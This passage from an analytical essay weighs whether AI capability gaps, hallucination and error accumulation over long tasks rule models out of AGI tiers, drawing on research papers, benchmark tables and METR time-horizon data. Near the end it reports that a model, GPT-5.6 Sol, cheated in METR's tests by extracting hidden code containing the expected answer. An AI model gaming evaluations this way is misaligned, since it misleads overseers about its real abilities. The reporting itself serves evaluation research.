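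Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, sort the gaps into five connected groups: keeping a persistent internal state, pursuing goals, monitoring oneself, interacting with an environment, and learning. They give some reason to think these gaps combine. For example, a long task may require a model to remember an earlier conclusion and revise it when new evidence arrives, and they report that many models revise unreliably even when the evidence is in front of them. But they drew the five groups from the literature, and grouping failures together doesn't show that one causes another.

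Researchers could find out whether a model's other abilities depend on a missing one by supplying it, for instance by giving the model a good memory, and seeing which other scores rise. Without such evidence, critics tend to assume that abilities depend on each other in models as they do in humans. This is the main objection to using dependence as a test for disqualification. GPT-5 gives reason to doubt the assumption, since it earned full marks for mathematics without lasting memory.

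### May tools, notes or a harness make up for it?

Step 3 depends on what counts as part of the system. Millière and Rathkopf mention a student who can't solve a problem in her head but solves it at once with pen and paper. We would credit her, not the paper, with knowing mathematics. Written intermediate steps play a similar role for language models. There are proofs that a model of the usual design cannot solve many kinds of sequential problem if it must answer immediately. Writing out the steps removes this limit, and the model produces all of them itself.

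ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at six settings of reasoning effort, using two harnesses. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the harness that kept only its own notes, and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the one that preserved its reasoning state. At the high setting, the second harness also reduced the cost from about $41,000 to about $19,000. It supplied no solutions and carried forward the model's own reasoning. The harness therefore mattered more than the effort setting, and the low scores seem to come from losing track of earlier work rather than from an inability to work out new games.

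That suggests allowing aids that help a system use or keep what it has worked out, but not aids that contain the answer or the skill. A calculator that a model calls at the right times falls in between. It is fair to compare the model with people who use calculators, but the comparison no longer measures the ability to calculate. Marcus and Brundage, whose ten tasks are discussed below, allow some tailoring of a system to each task but not a "completely bespoke system designed for a single task".

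One objection is that any system would pass if its boundary were drawn generously enough. A large team of engineers could wrap a weak model in so many hand-written procedures that the engineers would deserve the credit for its score. Akinrele and colleagues accept that add-on memories greatly improve what a model retains, but object that such memory stays "largely external to the model" and is not a continuously evolving state. That would be decisive if the definition concerned what happens inside the weights, but if it concerns what a system can do, they need to show a task on which external memory falls short. Live Science notes that rival developers can't use the harness with which Astra scored 99.9%. That makes the score a poor basis for ranking Astra against other models, but it has no bearing on whether Astra with that harness has the ability.

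### Does it show that the strong results are not what they seem?

Some failures matter mainly because they cast doubt on a model's successes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical tests on which models remained accurate when key inputs were missing, but became unstable when the questions changed slightly. If a model gives the right diagnosis without the information the diagnosis depends on, its accuracy doesn't measure how well it uses that information. Such a deficit can therefore weaken a claim of generality much more than its size suggests.

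They also cite a comparison of how people and models rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently withheld judgment or lowered their confidence, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when the input contained explicit signs of uncertainty. This is good evidence that the models are overconfident, but weaker evidence that their agreement with people elsewhere was illusory, since two competent judges can reach the same verdict by different criteria.

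The main objection, which Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism", assumes that a model's solution can't be general if it differs from the human one. They contrast two networks that can add. One has memorised an enormous table of sums, and it isn't competent at addition because it fails on any sum outside the table. The other is competent because it has learned a general procedure, even though no person uses that procedure.

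So a failure discredits a success only if it shows that the success depended on something like the table, and even that isn't conclusive. Researchers who looked inside networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap round, as hours do on a clock) found that a general procedure could already be present while memorised answers interfered with it. A network's test results improved once training had removed the memorised answers. Until then, its answers looked like those of a network that had only memorised. Millière and Rathkopf therefore recommend examining a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

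### Is there a reason it should persist?

In an example Firestone gives, people shown a cat with the skin texture of an elephant answered "cat", while most neural networks of the time answered "elephant". Researchers took this for a crucial difference between human and machine vision. Then a team kept the networks' design and changed only the training images, so that texture no longer indicated what the object was, and the networks began to identify objects by shape.

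Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. All nine stayed at or near chance on this task, which people find trivial, though they easily learned others, such as judging whether two shapes were touching. Firestone considers the usual excuses for such failures, such as people's sharper eyesight or a restricted choice of answers, and finds that they don't apply. He concludes that this difference between the networks and people was probably deep. However, the finding was about image classifiers, not today's language models.

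The test is therefore most useful for separating deficits that training can remove from those it can't. A deficit that goes away with more or different training doesn't show that language models are the wrong kind of system. ARC-AGI-3 is an example of how fast that can happen. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in spring 2026 that the top models scored below 1%, and that François Chollet, the researcher behind the benchmark, would regard any rapid improvement as real progress towards AGI. By September, Astra scored far above 1% on either harness.

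A proof that a deficit must persist would be stronger evidence than repeated failures, but only if it applies to the system being judged. The proofs about models that must answer immediately are sound, but they don't apply to models that write out their steps.

The test has two limits. First, a model that lacks a required ability does not qualify for the tier until it gains that ability, even if it will do so next year. Second, developers can fix a particular failure without giving the model the ability it lacks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* concedes that its chess example may not hold for the next model release, but says that its claim is about the missing ability, not the example. Finding out whether a new model has gained the ability requires testing it on tasks that nobody trained it to do.

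### Was the requirement fixed before the results were known?

A critic who is free to choose the requirement after seeing the results can always find something that the system does badly. The best-known attempt to prevent this is the bet that Gary Marcus made with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the terms on 30 December 2024. By the end of 2027, AI must be able to do at least eight of these:

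1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about plot, character and motive that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
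5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

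If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if it fails, Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges will decide, and may count a task as feasible if building a system to do it would take roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has built one. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in hardware.

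Marcus and Brundage describe four of the ten tasks as within the reach of ordinary adults, two as needing an expert, and four as at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. A system that does eight must therefore do at least two at the limit. One reader commented under the post that tasks 7 to 9 verge on superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage agreed only that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality, so the terms don't commit Marcus to the view that a system which does fewer is not general. The tasks are a reasonable way to confirm generality, but they weren't designed to rule it out and do that poorly, since most people can't do eight either.

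After Astra's release, Marcus brought up the ten tasks in his bet. In a post reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he wrote that no AI had yet succeeded on any of them, as far as he knew, and that he would like to see whether Astra could make progress. Forrester called Marcus's switch from the definition he co-wrote to the bet moving the goalposts. The dates are partly in Marcus's favour, since the bet is about ten months older than the definition and neither was a response to Astra. But choosing between two existing standards after the results are in still leaves some of the freedom that the test is meant to remove.

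AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) uses many standards at once, which makes its conclusion less dependent on any one of them. Dated 10 September, a week after Astra's launch, it compares the model with tests that researchers had proposed earlier, so none could have been devised to expose Astra's weaknesses. The tests include Turing's imitation game, the Lovelace Test (whether a machine can originate something that its designers can't account for), Steve Wozniak's coffee test, computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test, and the ten tasks of the bet.

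The comparison shows that little of this evidence exists. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it lists evidence from earlier GPT models under Astra's results, and AGI Society says that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions. AGI Society also warns against pooling the achievements of different systems. OpenAI credited a more capable internal model with its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and used Astra to formalise and check it. That work resembles the last task in the bet, but it is a single result, whereas Marcus and Brundage suggest in their notes a test on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, with all 20 correct.

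A requirement set early can turn out to be a bad one. In March 2025 researchers at UC San Diego found that people in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human. Chen and colleagues place this kind of conversation in their lowest tier of evidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that earlier chatbots passed such tests by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. A critic who drops a test for that reason hasn't necessarily moved the goalposts, if the reason would have been just as good had the machine failed.

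## False statements: why models make them and whether they disqualify

Every language model makes false statements, so critics who treat hallucination as a disqualifier can easily show that the deficit exists. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn.

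Most people who don't know a colleague's birthday say so. Whether a model's failure to do the same is a bad habit or a sign of a missing ability depends partly on what causes it.

### Why models make false statements

Models copy some false statements from their training text, which contains many errors. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would make false statements even if every sentence it learned from were true.

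Their proof connects writing with judging. Imagine a sorter that has to separate true statements from false ones. Half of the statements come from the training text, all of it true, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can do the sorting without any more training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. The sorter accepts a statement if its probability is above a cut-off and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues set the cut-off at 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods, and show that:

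err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of statements that the sorter gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. δ is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text that lie above the cut-off. It is small if the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain.

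The bound holds because each kind of sorting mistake implies that the model writes falsehoods. If the sorter accepts one falsehood in ten, the model gives each accepted falsehood a probability above the cut-off, so at least a tenth of its output must be false. If the sorter rejects true statements, part of the training text lies below the cut-off, and so does about the same share of a calibrated model's output. True statements are too few, and each too improbable, to account for that output, so most of it is false. The bound includes a factor of 2 because each kind of statement makes up only half of the sorter's test.

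If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the sorter can't tell the right date from the other 364. It does no better than chance, so err_iiv is about one half. Twice that is about 1, and |V|/|E| is tiny, so a calibrated model will get nearly every such birthday wrong.

To estimate how many facts are like this, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next item in a sample is of a new kind is roughly the share of items so far whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, there is about a 20% chance that her next sighting will be of a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss Einstein's birthday, which many documents repeat, but they are more likely to get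 a date wrong if it appears only in a single obituary.

The exact theorem subtracts a few terms from that 20%, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for 100 million, so the bound is much stronger for large collections of text than for small ones. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get close to this error rate, so the estimate isn't needlessly high.

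Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They pointed out that any model which gives every possible sentence some probability will sometimes state a falsehood, so the useful question is how often. Neither proof assumes that the model predicts one word at a time. Any system fitted to the distribution of human text will have the same problem, whatever its network design.

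Other false statements result from the way models receive text. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word one letter at a time and correctly answered 1. Reasoning can correct this kind of error, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

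### Why the guessing survives further training

These bounds apply to a base model, meaning one that has only learned to predict text. Further training removes some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but Kalai and colleagues think models keep guessing because of how the field scores them.

On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess can only help, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that sometimes answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for that answer. The tenth gives partial credit, though perhaps less than a fair answer that contains hallucinations would get.

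They propose putting a confidence threshold, t, into the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, while a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is zero when p equals t and positive only when p is higher. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it does better to decline. Without a penalty for errors, the same answer has an expected score of +0.6. Even the birthday guess, with one chance in 365, has a slightly positive expected score under right-or-wrong grading, but under the new rule its expected score is about −2.99.

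The arithmetic shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the problem it causes. Measuring that would require training similar models under both scoring rules and comparing them, and Kalai and colleagues don't report such an experiment. Three of the four work at OpenAI, which may prefer an explanation that blames the whole field's benchmarks.

### Proofs that no model can avoid it

Some researchers think it is mathematically unavoidable that language models make false statements. If developers could train models to stop making them, the false statements would be weak evidence about what kind of system a language model is.

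Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a function that a computer can calculate and that answers every question. They treat the truth as another such function, f, which gives the one correct answer to each question. They count a model as hallucinating if its answer differs from f's on even one question.

Their proof uses the diagonal argument with which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. The rows of a table list all models that run in a practical amount of time, which includes every existing one, with a separate row for each stage of training. The columns list every possible question, and each cell holds one model's answer to one question. The proof goes down the diagonal and defines f so that its answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, its answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every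 model then disagrees with f at least once. If f's answer to each question also differs from the answers of all the models higher up the table, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

A model can't escape by checking its own work, because a model together with its checking procedure is just another row in the table.

The argument is weak because Xu and colleagues construct f, the function that defines the true answers, to contradict the models, and nothing in the proof shows that the facts about birthdays or contract law are like that. For any single model, you could define the truth as "whatever this model doesn't answer", and the model would then be wrong about everything, including 2 + 2. They have proved that no training procedure can produce a model that will be right whatever the truth turns out to be. That is interesting as learning theory, but it gives no estimate of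 how often a model will be wrong about the actual world.

The proof assumes only that a computer could calculate the answers, so it also applies to people if a computer could in principle calculate theirs. Someone might reply that human minds do things no computer can, but that claim would need its own argument, and it would separate people from machines even if machines never hallucinated.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) adds a case where the correct answers are not chosen to make the model fail. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. A model that has to answer yes or no will therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, an engineer could store the correct answers to those in a list, and the model plus the list would solve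 the problem Turing proved unsolvable.

The argument would apply equally to a human programmer. It also applies only if the model must answer. A model that may say "I don't know" can avoid all false statements by answering only when it has a proof. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say that their general theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information about the truth from an outside source, such as a database.

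Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A question-and-answer database attached to a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Such a system would not be very useful, so the practical question is how rare false statements can become in a model that still answers most questions. Proofs that hallucination is inevitable don't address that. Suzuki, He, Tian and Wang also distinguish between whether hallucinations occur and how often in the title of their reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

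### What the published rates measure

Two people can correctly quote very different hallucination rates for the same model. SimpleQA, a test OpenAI released in late 2024, consists of short factual questions, and each answer counts as right, wrong or not attempted. *Why language models hallucinate*, an OpenAI web article with the same title as the paper, gives SimpleQA results for two of the company's models. The last two rows of the table below can be calculated from the first three.

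| SimpleQA result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, out of questions it answered | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, out of questions it didn't get right | 33% | 99% |

The hallucination rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini is 26%, 54% or 33%, depending on the denominator. The first is the chance that it makes a false statement when asked a question on the test. The second is the chance that an answer it gives is false, which is what a user needs to know to decide how far to trust it. The third is how often it gives a false answer when it doesn't give the right one. The older o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, the figure most scoreboards rank by, but made almost three times as many false statements.

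Reporters mix up these figures. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a newsletter item, reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and defines the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. The two figures can't be shares of the same total, because they add up to 142%. The model gave wrong answers to 88% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 40% of all questions.

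Testers usually switch off web search to measure what the model's weights contain. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test in which Wikipedia supports every answer, so a model with a search engine could look them up. The questions come from topics that many users ask about, but the researchers kept only questions that models still found hard. Error rates on such a test therefore overstate how often a model is wrong in ordinary use.

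### The newest scores

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned-up, 1,000-question version of OpenAI's SimpleQA test. When it came out that September, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Newer models have since replaced all three.

More recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics, from law and health to software, and they are hard. One asks which Arkansas county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 court case, and another asks in which version of a programming library a small feature first appeared. The model has no tools and is told that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer.

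The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question scores 0. The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and refusals.

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the record to 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 33 by April 2026, and in early September 2026 it listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Artificial Analysis relabelled the test version 1.1 at some point, so changes in the test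 may account for part of the rise.

Artificial Analysis published two of the figures in each row below, and its formulas give the other two. Because the published figures are rounded, the calculated ones could be off by a point or two.

| Model | Right | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of questions it didn't get right | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
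| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort (April 2026) | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort (September 2026) | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |

GPT-5.5 made many fewer false statements than GPT-5, yet its official hallucination rate was higher. It had learned more, so it got fewer questions wrong, but it guessed at a larger share of those it couldn't answer. Claude Fable 5.1 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus for the same reason. Whether hallucination seems to be getting better or worse therefore depends on which column of this table you use.

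MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the September list, 1%, which means that when it can't answer correctly, it almost never gives a wrong answer. Its name suggests that it has about a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Its low hallucination rate doesn't make it the most intelligent model on the list.

On a hard test without search, one of the two leading models of September 2026 still answered about a quarter of all questions incorrectly. That is a large share for a system whose users mostly can't check its answers.

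### Too many errors, or too little knowledge of its own limits?

Critics hold that reliability is part of competence, so a system that is wrong this often doesn't have the ability it appears to have. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories too, which, as Johnson reports, don't stop them from making important contributions.

People invent answers in much the same way. Neuropsychologists call it provoked confabulation when someone doesn't know the answer to a question and gives one anyway. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses this method to collect human-made falsehoods. One answer, about an American retirement account called a Roth IRA, invents a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and compulsory payments from the age of 65. It uses proper financial vocabulary, just as a chatbot's inventions do. But the method depends on people answering when they don't know,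 so it doesn't show how often people invent answers when they are free to say "I don't know".

Comparing models with people on AA-Omniscience would be odd, because Jackson and colleagues designed the questions so that only an expert in the field would know the answers. If the 42 topics were equally large, a specialist who answered every question on one topic correctly and declined the rest would score about 2 on the index, against 43 for Claude Fable 5.1. The model knows far more than the specialist, but it made about 1,440 false statements and she would have made none.

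Any disqualifying deficit here is therefore unlikely to be a lack of knowledge. A better candidate is poor calibration, which for a single answer means not knowing how likely you are to be right. The 73% in the table seems to prove this deficit. When Claude Fable 5.1 lacked the right answer, it said so at most about a quarter of the time, despite instructions to do so.

A high hallucination rate is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it seems. Imagine a perfectly calibrated model facing 100 questions. It has no information about 9 of them and declines those. It is 74% confident in its answer to each of the other 91, and gets 67 right and 24 wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of the 33 questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining, which is 24 out of 33, or 73%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the same scores.

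This model was right to answer at 74%, because the index takes off one point for an error, which corresponds to a threshold of 50% in the rule of Kalai and colleagues. But the instructions don't give a threshold, so a model has to guess how sure it must be to answer. They also tell it to give just the answer, with no explanation, which leaves little room for "probably Faulkner County, but check". The published figures are therefore consistent with both good and bad self-knowledge.

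Other evidence suggests that models have some self-knowledge but don't always use it. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model, and less so after further training. Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which a model's internal activity helped to predict whether its answer was correct. In the SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the questions but got almost as many right as o4-mini, which declined hardly any. If the two models knew roughly the same facts and gpt-5-thinking-mini had declined at random, it would have got only about 12% right, but it got 22%. This suggests that it had some idea of which questions to skip, though the two models may differ in what they know.

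OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* had already reported a similar pattern. Its early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, left more questions unanswered than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o did. OpenAI suggested that they might be using the extra thinking to recognise questions they couldn't answer. A model that answers more questions correctly can also be worse at recognising which ones it can't answer. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got 16% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 got 39% right and had a rate of 81%.

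These false statements look more like a failure of performance than a lack of competence, in the terms Firestone borrows from cognitive science. This fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation that models learn in training not to express uncertainty because tests reward them for leaving it out.

They also describe an experiment that could settle the matter. It gives a model the same questions several times, with a different confidence threshold in the instructions each time, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes to match. At a threshold of 90%, more than 90% of the answers it still gives should be right. A model that still answered with 74% accuracy after these instructions would either not know its own limits or be unable to act on what it knows, and either would be a real deficit. The test could use existing question sets and needs no access to the model's internals.

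### Which tiers it would rule out

Even a proven deficit would not exclude a model from every level of Google DeepMind's scale, since the Emerging level already includes chatbots that often get facts wrong. At the Competent level and above, the answer depends on whether self-knowledge is required, which Morris and colleagues leave open.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat hallucination as disqualifying, as they do any lost point. One of their sample questions asks for the key strategy with which Napoleon won his South African campaign, and a good answer points out that he never fought there. This seems a fair thing to require of a well-educated adult, and much fairer than the Arkansas farm example. GPT-5's score of zero doesn't show how current systems would do, so someone would need to put such questions to Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

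Hendrycks and colleagues call reliance on search a "capability contortion", meaning that models use a strength to cover for a weakness, in this case their inability to retrieve stored knowledge reliably. As with notes and calculators, this objection is weaker if general intelligence is defined by the ability to do work, since people look things up all the time on the job.

But a model that can search still needs to know what it does and doesn't know. Jackson and colleagues point out that a poorly calibrated model will search when it doesn't need to and fail to search when it should. Kalai and colleagues add that when a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing. So a model with access to the internet could still state a falsehood because nothing prompted it to check.

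Failing to recognize that one might be wrong matters most under OpenAI's charter, because it demands autonomy. An accountant who is unsure of a tax rule can look it up and still do her job properly, but if she is wrong about the rule and doesn't suspect it, she will put the wrong figure into the accounts, and everything she later calculates from it will be wrong too.

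## How errors add up over long tasks

The longer the job, the more chances an accountant has to enter a wrong figure without suspecting it. If language models work the same way, they may be unable to do long tasks at all, because even a very small error rate adds up.

### Independent steps

Suppose an agent fails at each step with probability ε, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of finishing a task of T steps is then:

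(1 − ε)^T

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has about a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps and less than a 1% chance of finishing 500. At 99.9%, it has about a 37% chance of finishing 1,000. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent complete tasks about ten times longer with the same chance of success, but any error rate above zero still limits how long the tasks can be.

Some experiments fit this formula well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 attempts by nine models at decision-making tasks of different lengths. Success rates fell geometrically as the number of steps grew, and no model was perfectly reliable per step on any task hard enough to test it. An agent can therefore do well on short tasks and much worse on longer ones. By the formula, an agent that finishes 80% of 8-step tasks will finish only about 41% of 32-step ones.

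*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that most of its ten models did worse than the formula predicts. Qwen3 30B, for example, finished 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where the formula predicts 33%. The paper interprets this as evidence that one error makes the next more likely. But the longer tasks may simply be harder. DeepSeek V3 failed early in 2% of short tasks and 11% of very long ones, and accumulated mistakes can't contribute much to a failure near the start. The ten models' average success rate also rose slightly, from 50.5% on long tasks to 52.1% on very long ones, which compounding alone can't explain.

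### When an agent can undo its mistakes

The formula assumes that every error is fatal. Suppose instead that the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors. Its chance of finishing becomes:

(1 − ε(1 − r))^T

An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time. Its success rate still falls as tasks get longer, but ten times more slowly than if it repaired none.

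Errors don't add up if the agent catches each one at once and can redo the step. If a programmer's tests catch every mistake, an agent that gets 99% of steps right needs about 101 attempts to finish a 100-step task, and it almost never fails. So the argument applies only to errors that an agent doesn't notice or can't reverse. It works best for tasks like writing out a solution to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs, where one illegal move spoils the answer. It applies poorly to debugging a program, because mistakes there are usually easy to notice.

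Agents have become better at recovering from errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sorted failed runs from two OpenAI models by cause. Repeating an action that didn't work caused 12 of 31 failed runs for the older model, a version of GPT-4, and 2 of 32 for the newer one, o1. The paper also describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet put code in the wrong place, botched several attempts to move it, and then rewrote the whole file.

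The newer model, o1, had other problems. Half of its failures, which were on harder tasks, came from abandoning the task or submitting an answer without checking it. All the models had trouble when they got no feedback on whether they were right. In one task, the instructions mentioned a file explaining how to use a piece of software, but the agents usually guessed and read the file only after getting an error message. Without that message, the guess would have stayed in the work. Agents that run simulated businesses sometimes derail and never recover. When a harness compacts a long history, an early mistake may survive in the summary as a settled fact.

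### How METR measures length

Nobody can calculate how long a task an agent can manage from its error rate alone, because that also depends heavily on how well it recovers from errors. METR, the non-profit where Kwa and most of the other researchers worked, measures it directly and expresses it as the time a skilled person needs for the task. Agents typically finish the same task several times faster.

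The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. One 3-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, a 56-minute one is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an 8-hour one is to write a much faster version of a trading simulator. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Researchers estimated the lengths of the rest. Each agent tried each task about eight times.

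METR fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task of length t, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The parameters h and β are fitted for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which p is 80%, is h divided by 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

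The 50% horizons include the following. METR enlarged its suite in early 2026, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

| Model | Year | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o1 | 2024 | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 1 h 50 min |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 h 17 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2025 | 2 h 42 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 h 49 min |
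| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time at 207 days, and more recent estimates are nearer four months. Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The next month, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how the cheating runs are counted. It is about 11.3 hours if they count as failures, as METR's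 method requires, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. If METR excludes them, the estimate is 71 hours. The 95% interval for that estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler explanation of METR's results. Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Success then decays as a radioactive substance does:

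p = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. Each additional h of work halves the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the independent-steps formula with minutes in place of steps. It has one parameter per agent, while METR's curve has two, and Ord found that it fitted the 2025 data about equally well.

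The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that gives 19 minutes, and METR's figure was 15, which is close enough given the noise.

Claude Opus 4.5 is a much worse fit. Its 50% horizon on the original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes.

In February 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in his post *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a new analysis that uses the Weibull curve. This curve has a second parameter, k, that describes how the failure rate changes. If k is 1, the rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6. That would mean an agent makes most of its fatal mistakes early, and one that gets past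 the start is fairly unlikely to make one later.

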